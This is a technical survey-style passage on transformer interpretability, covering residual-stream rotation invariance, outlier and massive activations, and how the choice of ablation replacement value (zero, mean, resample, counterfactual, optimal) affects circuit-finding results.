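The residual stream is different because everything that reads from it or writes to it does so through a matrix. Write one MLP layer as

x′ = x + W₂σ(W₁N(x) + b₁) + b₂

where N is the normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. In its simplest form, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Now choose any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Feed the layer Qx instead of x, and change the weights as follows:

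W₁ → W₁Qᵀ, W₂ → QW₂, b₂ → Qb₂

Q does not change the length of a vector, so N(Qx) = QN(x). The inputs to the neurons become

W₁QᵀN(Qx) + b₁ = W₁QᵀQN(x) + b₁ = W₁N(x) + b₁

which is what they were before. The neurons therefore take the same values z, and the output is Qx + QW₂z + Qb₂ = Qx′, the old output rotated by Q. Attention works the same way. If we also rotate the embeddings and multiply the final matrix by Qᵀ, the logits don't change at all. The embeddings, the final matrix and all the layers must share one Q, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because they all add to or read from the same sum.

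Most real normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which does not commute with Q, so the scales first have to move into W₁. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. Building the subtraction into the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream keeps the mean at zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

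Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved this invariance in *SliceGPT* (2024) and used it to shrink models. They rotated the stream onto its principal components and deleted the coordinates with the least variance, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotations to store weights and activations more accurately in 4 bits. A few very large coordinates make rounding to 4 bits inaccurate, and a suitable random rotation spreads the large values over all coordinates. In the residual stream, the rotation can be merged into the weights, so it adds no computation at run time. Inside the MLP, the activation function prevents this, so the model has to compute an extra rotation after the activation function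 on every run, and only the inverse can be merged into W₂.

A model and a copy whose residual stream is rotated by Q give the same answers, and ablating any neuron or attention head gives the same score in both. Scores for residual coordinates differ, because ablating coordinate i of the copy is the same as ablating the direction Qᵀe_i of the original, where e_i is the i-th coordinate axis. A finding about "coordinate 300" therefore depends on the basis used to write the residual stream.

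### Special coordinates in trained models

If training ignored the coordinates, each feature in the residual stream would point in a random direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

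They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that grows as extreme values become more common. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Three explanations seemed possible:

- LayerNorm treats coordinates separately. But a model trained with a version that gives the same result in any orthonormal basis had outliers at least as strong.
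- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well.
- Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales the update of every weight separately. This was the only suspect left, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

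In models trained with the same random rotation at every layer, the outliers vanished from the residual stream and appeared in the coordinates of the layers' weight matrices. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, so they seem to arise only when many layers work in the same coordinates. All of these models reached the same loss, so a transformer can do without special coordinates.

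Adam could produce them because its training path depends on the axes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the weights, the step rotates with them. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On its first step, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a move along (1, 1), but if we rotate the axes so that the same gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves straight along the gradient.

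A direct comparison of the two algorithms supports this. In a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, Adam pushed the kurtosis more than 100 above the normal value of 3. When the same model was trained by SGD with momentum, the kurtosis stayed at about 3 throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This shows that Adam was the cause in one small model and makes it the likely cause in large ones.

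### Do different models share coordinates?

Special coordinates could still be different in every model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. For pairs of copies, McCann found the rotation that best maps one model's residual activations onto the other's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers it did worse than predicting the average activation. After the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

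McCann argues that these rotations are uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their eigenvalues also followed the random pattern. But both results are also possible if the models share the same coordinates in a different order. For example, shifting all 512 coordinates by one place gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. In a more informative test, McCann searched for the reordering closest to each rotation and found it only about 7% closer than the identity, which is what such a search finds for a random rotation.

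de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, did find something shared, but not much. They ran 12 language models on 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another, and checked the match on sentences they had held out. The average correlation was 0.27. When they rotated a model at random before matching, it was 0.25. The gap was positive for all 12 pairs of models they tested, yet the best rotation they could find did far better than either. The coordinates also matched linguistic features such as grammatical correctness slightly better than random directions did.

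These results are compatible if the shared part is small. De Varda and colleagues found a gap of just 0.009 to 0.017 at the end of training, up from close to zero at the start, in Pythia models that differ only in their random initialization and data order. These included the 70-million-parameter size that McCann used. A test on the whole rotation matrix could easily miss a tendency that weak. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the tendency may come from the MLPs, because a residual coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons may respond most strongly to the same inputs as those neurons.

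Vision networks have more similar axes than language models do. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that axes in vision networks align better than chance even across different architectures and datasets, and de Varda and colleagues note that this alignment comes much closer to what the best possible rotation achieves than it does in language models.

### Disabling the outlier dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) provide the clearest evidence that some residual coordinates matter more than others. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and several related models. Each layer in these models ends with a LayerNorm, so setting the LayerNorm's scale and bias to zero for one coordinate zeroes that coordinate in the layer's output. Throughout each model, they disabled the coordinates whose scale and bias were both unusually far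 from average in many layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, numbers 308 and 381.

| Model | Coordinates disabled | Loss, intact | Loss, random coordinates | Loss, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

This effect depends on the outliers sitting at the same position in layer after layer, not just on their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same number of weights in BERT-base but chose those with the largest biases anywhere in the model, the loss rose only to 3.42.

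The two outliers matter most for different tasks, and their effects interact. Disabling 308 lowered BERT-base's score by 23.4 points on a sentence-similarity task but only 2.2 on judging grammar. Disabling 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, disabling 308 alone lowered the score by 0.6 points and disabling 381 alone by 3.4, but disabling both lowered it by 20.8, so ablating them only one at a time would have missed most of their importance.

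GPT-2 large was more robust. Disabling its most important coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

The experiment compares coordinates with other coordinates, not with random directions, so it does not show that coordinates as a group matter more than directions in a rotated basis. A random direction in BERT-base would overlap only about 4% with any one outlier coordinate, so ablating it would presumably do little. The model is fragile along a few axes, which ablations in most other bases would not reveal.

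These particular coordinates are also not necessary for the tasks. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outliers *before* fine-tuning BERT-base on each task, its scores were within 3 points of the full model's. Two published versions of BERT-base have their outliers at different positions.

It is also unclear how much information the ablation removed. The outlier coordinates took abnormally large values on up to 95% of tokens. Setting such a coordinate to zero removes both any information it carries about the input and a large offset present for nearly every input. Losing the offset alone could disrupt the later layers.

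## What value should replace an ablated component?

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so experimenters have to choose what an ablation writes in its place. For BERT's outlier coordinates, a value other than zero could have kept the large offset and removed only the variation around it.

Five replacement values cover most published work. Write h(p) for a component's value on prompt p, and r for its replacement.

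| Method | Replacement value r | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Effect of the whole output, offset included |
| Mean | E[h(p′)], the average over a dataset | Effect of the variation around the average |
| Resample | h(p′), for a random prompt p′ | Effect of supplying another input's value |
| Counterfactual | h(π(p)), where π(p) is an edited copy of p | Effect of the difference between p and its edited copy |
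| Optimal | The constant c that minimises E[L(c, p)] | Damage that remains under the best constant |

L(c, p) is the gap between the full model's output on p and its output with the component held at c. Many papers, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also use the term "resample ablation" for the counterfactual method.

The replacement value can affect the result a lot or hardly at all. *Through the Looking Glass* kept a circuit and replaced everything else, and the prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros but only 3% when they were resampled values. In contrast, the ranking of backup heads by Gong and colleagues stayed stable under four replacement rules.

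### The error from each replacement

Suppose a component's value is a single number x with mean μ and variance σ², and later layers simply add it to the output with weight 1. Replacing x with r changes the output by r − x. If r is independent of x and has mean m and variance s², the mean squared error is

E[(r − x)²] = σ² + s² + (m − μ)²

The variances add because r and x are independent, and the last term is the square of the average difference. Three methods follow directly:

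- Zero ablation has m = 0 and s² = 0, so its error is σ² + μ².
- Mean ablation has m = μ and s² = 0, so its error is σ².
- Resample ablation has m = μ and s² = σ², so its error is 2σ².

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (μ = 10, σ² = 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal without offset (μ = 0, σ² = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signal with offset (μ = 10, σ² = 1) | 101 | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes the constant look a hundred times as important as the signal without offset, while the other two methods make it look inert. All of these scores are correct, because removing the constant would shift the output by 10 but lose no information about the input.

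Resampling increases the average loss twice as much as mean ablation does because the replacement value also varies. This factor is the same for every component, so the two methods rank components identically here. The mean is also the constant that minimizes the loss, so optimal ablation and mean ablation are equivalent. They can differ if later layers respond nonlinearly or the loss is not squared error.

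A counterfactual value is statistically dependent on x. If it has the same mean and variance σ² as x, and correlation ρ with x, the mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ). If a component takes the same value on the original and counterfactual prompts, the replacement changes nothing, so the component scores zero however much it varies over the dataset.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by a misleading replacement, which leads the model to treat the input as a different one or creates a combination that never occurred in training. In the formula, σ² is the deletion term and s² + (m − μ)² is the spoofing term.

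### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest real case of a constant that looks both vital and inert. The paper defines an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the state of a short sentence. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. BERT's outlier coordinates, by contrast, are large on most tokens.

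Massive activations hardly vary. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. By the formula above, zeroing it causes about 330 times the squared error of setting it to its mean.

Sun and colleagues changed these few activations in layer 2, where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their means left it at 5.47. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with zeros, but was 68.94% with means. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not hurt performance.

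A researcher who tried only zero ablation might call these four activations the most important numbers in the model, while one who tried only mean ablation might ignore them. From both results, we can say that the model needs their offset but makes almost no use of their variation. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases.

Later work qualifies this in two ways. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, and found that zeroing is not always harmful. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

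| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In these experiments, each text began with the usual start marker, which the 2024 experiments had left out. This may be why LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity is finite here. The results showed no clear way to predict which models would collapse. The size of an offset therefore does not determine how much the network depends on it.

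The other qualification is that the network uses the offset, so the damage from zeroing it would be far from the simple addition in the linear example. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the offset through the network. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream. When the next layers normalise the stream, these values dominate the vector's length, so all the other coordinates shrink to almost nothing and the attention heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the text. Many heads use this constant vector as a default place to put their attention. Zeroing the huge values would destroy it and enlarge the other coordinates.

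They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. The collapse under zero ablation therefore shows that a particular trained model relies on a constant, not that a language model has to store one this way.

### Is zero neutral?

Zero ablation needs no dataset, and it suits the question of whether the rest of the network can produce a behaviour without any output from the component. For some units, such as dictionary features, zero is also the natural "off" value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zero partly because the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in pilot tests. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs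 the heads under complete removal.

The main objection is that for most components zero is an arbitrary number. Ahmad and colleagues show what can go wrong by placing every replacement value on a single scale, which they call the dose. Suppose a neuron has value a on one statement and a′ on its opposite. Let m be the midpoint of these values and Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value r then has the dose

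λ = 2(m − r)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 removes the difference between the two.

For example, suppose the neuron is at 5 on a true statement and at 3 on its false counterpart. Zeroing it gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron far past its usual value for "false". On the false statement the dose is +4, which exaggerates the signal already there. In both cases, zeroing makes the statement look extremely false and removes nothing useful to the experimenter.

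Mean ablation does better if the dataset is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues note that it is neutral only on average. With a mean of 4, the dose is 0 for the pair above. For another pair, with values 4.2 and 4.0, the same mean gives the first statement a dose of −1, which is a complete swap. With resampling, the dose depends on the other input.

### Mean and peak ablation

Mean ablation keeps the offset and gives the same result every time, but the experimenter must still decide what to average over. Owen and colleagues computed separate means for the first token and for later tokens because massive activations differ greatly in size between the two, and a single mean would have been wrong for both.

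A deeper problem with mean ablation is that a component may never take its mean value. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and later layers use only x². The output is always 1, so it doesn't depend on which of the two values x takes. But mean ablation sets x to 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes the component appear to matter. Resampling x gives +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1.

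Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a unit's activation with its most common value, which they called peak ablation. They sorted the unit's activations into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. Their units were the entries of attention heads' outputs before the matrix that writes to the residual stream. Most of these units had activations that were roughly symmetric around zero, so their mean and peak were both close to zero. A minority did not, and some of those had two peaks, both away from zero.

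They then ablated half of these units at random in Mistral 7B, whose next-token accuracy is normally 60.1%. Accuracy fell to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Resampling left only 18% to 27%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so this was a harsher test than resampling from ordinary inputs. But when they ablated 90% of the units in RoBERTa, zeros preserved more accuracy than peak values (11.2% versus 6.4%). In an image model, peak values, means and zeros gave about the same results.

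In the linear example, replacing a unit's value with the peak can never do better than replacing it with the mean. The peak's advantage must come from nonlinear layers, which may handle a common value better than a rare one. If a unit has two equal peaks, however, the method must use one of them, which inserts the signal associated with that peak.

### Resampling and causal scrubbing

Much of the case for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for testing an explanation of a network. The explanation implies that some activations can be swapped between certain inputs, so the experimenter swaps them and checks whether average performance stays about the same. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the experimenter can replace its activation with the one it has on any input in the dataset, which is resample ablation.

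Supporters of the method have three objections to zero and mean ablation. First, setting a component to zero or its mean can put the network in states it would never normally enter, as in the x² example. Second, the effect on performance can be accidental. If a network that predicts a number happens to give higher answers when a component is at its mean, mean ablation will hurt on inputs where the network already predicts too high and help where it predicts too low, even if the component is irrelevant. Third, a constant removes variation that later layers may respond to.

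Setting a component to zero can hide its importance if the network has learned to compensate for its absence. Suppose a network normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero because modules were randomly switched off during training. Setting M2 to zero then activates M3, so M2 looks unimportant. If M2's output is resampled instead, the network uses a plausible but wrong value and performance falls.

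But the example can also support the other side. Both experiments remove the information in M2, and in one of them the network still performs well. By Li and Janson's definitions, the additional damage from resampling is spoofing. That damage shows that the network *uses* M2, not that it needs M2 to perform well. I think the dispute is mainly about what the experiment is for. A researcher who wants to describe the normal computation has reason to resample, while one who wants to know how much the component's information improves performance has reason not to.

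*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that causal scrubbing can also fail to reject a false hypothesis, because it compares averages and opposite effects can cancel. If a swap raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it equally on others, the average does not change. Comparing results input by input would reveal at least some of these cases.

### Counterfactual prompts

An edited prompt can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, whereas a random input changes everything. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from an edited prompt over zero and mean ablation, and they add that it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. If the prompt changes from "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching misses any component that encodes only that the answer is a country, because its value is the same on both prompts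 (ρ = 1 in the formula above).

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also use counterfactual values in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, because a component then takes only values it would have on some input. They warn that the edited prompt largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it produces the right name.

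How the experimenter corrupts a prompt can matter just as much. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored clean MLP outputs in corrupted runs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping key words for similar ones or by adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak with swapped words.

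Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise to the embeddings, because noise may disrupt the model's usual mechanisms. On IOI, noise made one head that helps detect the repeated name look harmful. The head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared. On some arithmetic tasks, word swaps gave a more concentrated effect than noise did. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss every result obtained with noise, though.

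Li and Janson object that good edited prompts are hard to construct outside narrow tasks. The original and edited prompts usually need to match token by token, and the researcher has to judge what counts as a neutral edit. The replacement value also depends on the original prompt and may leak useful information about it, so they call this a partial ablation. Partial ablation helps when tracing one specific difference between prompts, but is a drawback when measuring everything a component contributes.

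### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component's information. To measure this, they hold the component at the constant that minimises the average gap between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Any such replacement draws its value r from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from holding the component at each possible r. That average can't be lower than the loss from the optimal constant, which is the lowest for any r. Any loss beyond this minimum must be spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements.

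For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage on IOI as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By Li and Janson's argument, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score did not come from lost information. Resampling seems to have done nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, which is close to the factor in the linear example.

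Optimal ablation also produced the component ranking closest to that from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This agreement is only indirect support for optimal ablation, however, because Li and Janson themselves have doubts about the counterfactual method.

They applied the same idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject of a sentence with a trained constant instead of adding noise to it. The constant showed more clearly which layers matter. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas the peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

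One objection is that a fitted constant can capture what is common to the task. If the answer is "yes" on 90% of prompts, and one component alone determines it, a constant that always pushes towards "yes" will be right 90% of the time. The component then gets a low score even though it determines every answer. Li and Janson could answer that the constant carries no information about the particular prompt, which is true, but the score then depends heavily on how varied the prompts are.

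The best constant may also be a value that the component never takes, an objection that Mueller and colleagues mention to constants in general. It also depends on what else is ablated, and retraining constants for every candidate circuit would be far too slow, so search methods that test connections one at a time can't use optimal ablation directly. Spoofing does not fully disappear either, because every available constant may suggest something about the input.

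### How the replacement interacts with the basis

The linear example extends to a whole state with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. If we measure damage by the squared change in the state, ablating a direction v of length one gives these errors:

- zero: vᵀΣv + (v·μ)²
- mean: vᵀΣv
- resample: 2vᵀΣv

Only zero ablation removes the offset, and the basis determines whether the offset looks localised or distributed. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates of the first token give its state a length of about 3,000. In the model's own coordinates, zeroing the larger one moves the state by about 2,557. After a random rotation of the 4,096 dimensions, the offset typically has a component of 46 along each axis, so zeroing a single axis would hardly change the state.

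The effect of zero ablation also depends on the choice of origin. If we add a constant vector k to the neurons' values z and subtract W₂k from b₂, the MLP output W₂z + b₂ stays the same, but zeroing a neuron now changes that output by a different amount. Mean, resampled and optimal replacement values shift along with the neurons' values, so ablation scores that use them do not change.

Rotating the state also rotates its mean, so mean-ablating a given direction has the same result in any basis. This is generally not true of peak values, because the most common value along a diagonal may not match the most common values along the two axes. The result of mean ablation can still depend on whether we ablate before or after a nonlinear step. If a neuron's input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, mean ablation before a ReLU makes its output 0, but mean ablation after the ReLU makes it 0.5.

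Resampling keeps each component's values realistic but can create combinations that never otherwise occur. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, so the state is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If we resample only the first coordinate, half of the results are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which the later layers have never received.

Principal components solve the problem in this example. All the variation lies along (1, 1)/√2, and the component along (1, −1)/√2 is always zero, so resampling either one alone always gives a state that really occurs.

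In general, though, principal components are only uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. Suppose the state is (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely, so it always lies on a circle. The coordinates are uncorrelated in every rotated basis, so any pair of perpendicular axes can serve as the principal components. If we resample one coordinate, the state becomes (cos θ′, sin θ), whose length can be anything from 0 to √2. Mean and zero ablation also move it off the circle, to (0, sin θ). Rotating the basis doesn't fix this, but taking both coordinates from the same other input keeps the state on the circle, which means treating the whole plane as a single component.

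## How far do circuit findings depend on the replacement value?

A faithfulness test replaces everything outside a circuit, which is often most of the model, so the replacement value may matter far more than when a researcher ablates one component. Miller and colleagues tested its effect in 2024 on three circuits that other researchers had published, keeping each circuit fixed and changing only the value.

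### Retesting published circuits

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by setting the heads outside it to their average outputs on prompts with three different names, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues used outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, faithfulness fell significantly (p = 0.00001). They repeated the comparison on edges, the connections between pairs of components. Individual outputs again gave lower scores than averages, but the difference was not significant.

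Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, as the error formula for a linear component would lead us to expect. An average over n prompts has variance σ²/n, so the mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n). The error is 2σ² for resample ablation, where n = 1, and falls toward the mean-ablation value of σ² as n grows. Wang and colleagues averaged about seven prompts per sentence template, so their "mean" still had some of the randomness of resampling.

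The second circuit completes Python documentation in a model with four attention layers and no MLPs. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it, the circuit performed much better if they replaced the edges' values with means than with resampled values. They point out that the circuit's discoverers, who had resampled whole heads, might have trusted it less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had mean-ablated edges.

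The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. If we mean-ablate the whole of its model, Pythia-2.8B, accuracy falls to about 33%, which is chance. If we resample the whole model, accuracy falls to 0%, because the second prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model simply answers for that athlete. The circuit also scored 0% with everything else resampled. This does not show that the circuit lacks the right answer, since the resampled parts were supplying a wrong one. (Its discoverers were only looking for the place where recall happens, so the result does not refute them.)

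The fully ablated model's score, or floor, affects faithfulness even when a circuit does reasonably well, because the formula subtracts it from both the circuit's score and the full model's score. Suppose a circuit gets 50% of answers right and the full model gets all of them. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.5 if the floor is 0%, but only 0.25 if the floor is 33%.

### Why a circuit needs an ablation method

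These retests don't rule out that one replacement value is correct and the others are mistakes. To examine this, Miller and colleagues used a model whose algorithm is known exactly. The model comes from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

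The model has an edge that runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge, and this information is the same for every string, whatever its letters are.

If we zero the edge, the head loses the positions and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If we resample the edge from another string, the head receives the same positions as before and nothing changes, so the edge doesn't belong. Both results are correct. Whether to include the edge depends on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task, which we can't determine from the prompts or the model.

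The disagreement had already affected a benchmark. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model, counting the edge as part of the true circuit. All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the two algorithms that had scored whole components so that all three scored edges, and compared their output with the edges that matter under resampling. All three recovered those edges perfectly. The algorithms had looked inaccurate because their ablation method didn't match the one used to define the original circuit.

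Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit is defined only once the researcher has fixed the ablation method and metric, as well as the task and prompts. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take that prediction as given. This distinction is clean in a compiled model, but in a trained model zeros also remove offsets unrelated to the task, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. A circuit that still performs the task under zero ablation therefore has to include the components that supply those offsets.

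Patching between counterfactual prompts can produce circuits that lack parts most people would want included. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which the model has to copy a variable's name to the last token. The name varies between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair, so patching never disturbs the copying and the circuit can omit it. In early experiments, patching made high scores much easier to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits. Mean ablation gave more complete ones because an average over many names does not contain the right name.

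### Results that survived a change of value

Some circuit findings hardly depend on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples all give sums that are one too high, so the model learns to add one to its own answer. The researchers ablated the heads they thought were responsible, using zeros, means from ordinary addition, and values specific to each prompt. With all three, the model always gave the ordinary sum.

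*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* runs a much broader check, on six tasks and five models. It ablates a task's circuit, meaning the components that recur across examples of the task, and computes two scores. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and type, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more accuracy points a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. The main experiments replace the ablated components with zeros, and an appendix repeats them with averages over the corrupted prompts of the task under test. EAP-IG and RelP are two fast gradient-based methods for choosing the components.

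| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both main conclusions held when means replaced zeros. Ablating circuits of heads and MLPs damages other tasks about as much as their own, while ablating circuits of neurons mostly damages their own. For EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLPs, the gap between own-task and other-task damage rose only from 0.7 points with zeros to 1.6 with means. This small rise suggests that the first conclusion isn't an artefact of zeros. It could easily have been one, because zeroing an MLP block removes its offset, which might break every task.

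Individual numbers changed more. The necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one version of Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the specificity gap of RelP's neuron circuits rose from 17.9 to 29.3 points. The random control probably helps keep the necessity scores stable, because any general damage from zeros also affects the control and is subtracted. The appendix does not include a test of resampling.

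### Results that did not

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits by replacing the value of every edge outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt. When mean ablation was used instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of zero, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. In models without the extra training, the circuits that still worked with other replacement values generally included most of the model. The paper suggests that circuits are more sensitive to the replacement value when more edges are replaced.

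That would explain why the results of the previous two studies were so stable, since both removed only a small part of the model. This is only a rough rule, though, because the choice between zeros and means was decisive in LLaMA2-7B even when just four massive activations were replaced.

Zero ablation can also make the wrong components look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, a 2026 study of adapting models to languages with little training data, kept selected heads and zeroed all the others. In Llama-3B, keeping a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" preserved accuracy better than keeping any other set, including the circuit, on several languages. But removing that set from the intact model did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the model had redundant heads, or that zeroing the others removed some that were interfering.

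Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, though their results need careful reading. They tested whether models copy rare words with a different mechanism from common ones. In their task, the model sees five words followed by a sixth, then sees the same five again and has to predict the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control mixture. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output.

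Circuits from different bands contained different edges. To test whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose. Specialised edges should raise accuracy more on their own band than on the others. The table shows this own-band advantage in percentage points for three ways of replacing everything outside the circuit.

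| Pythia model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
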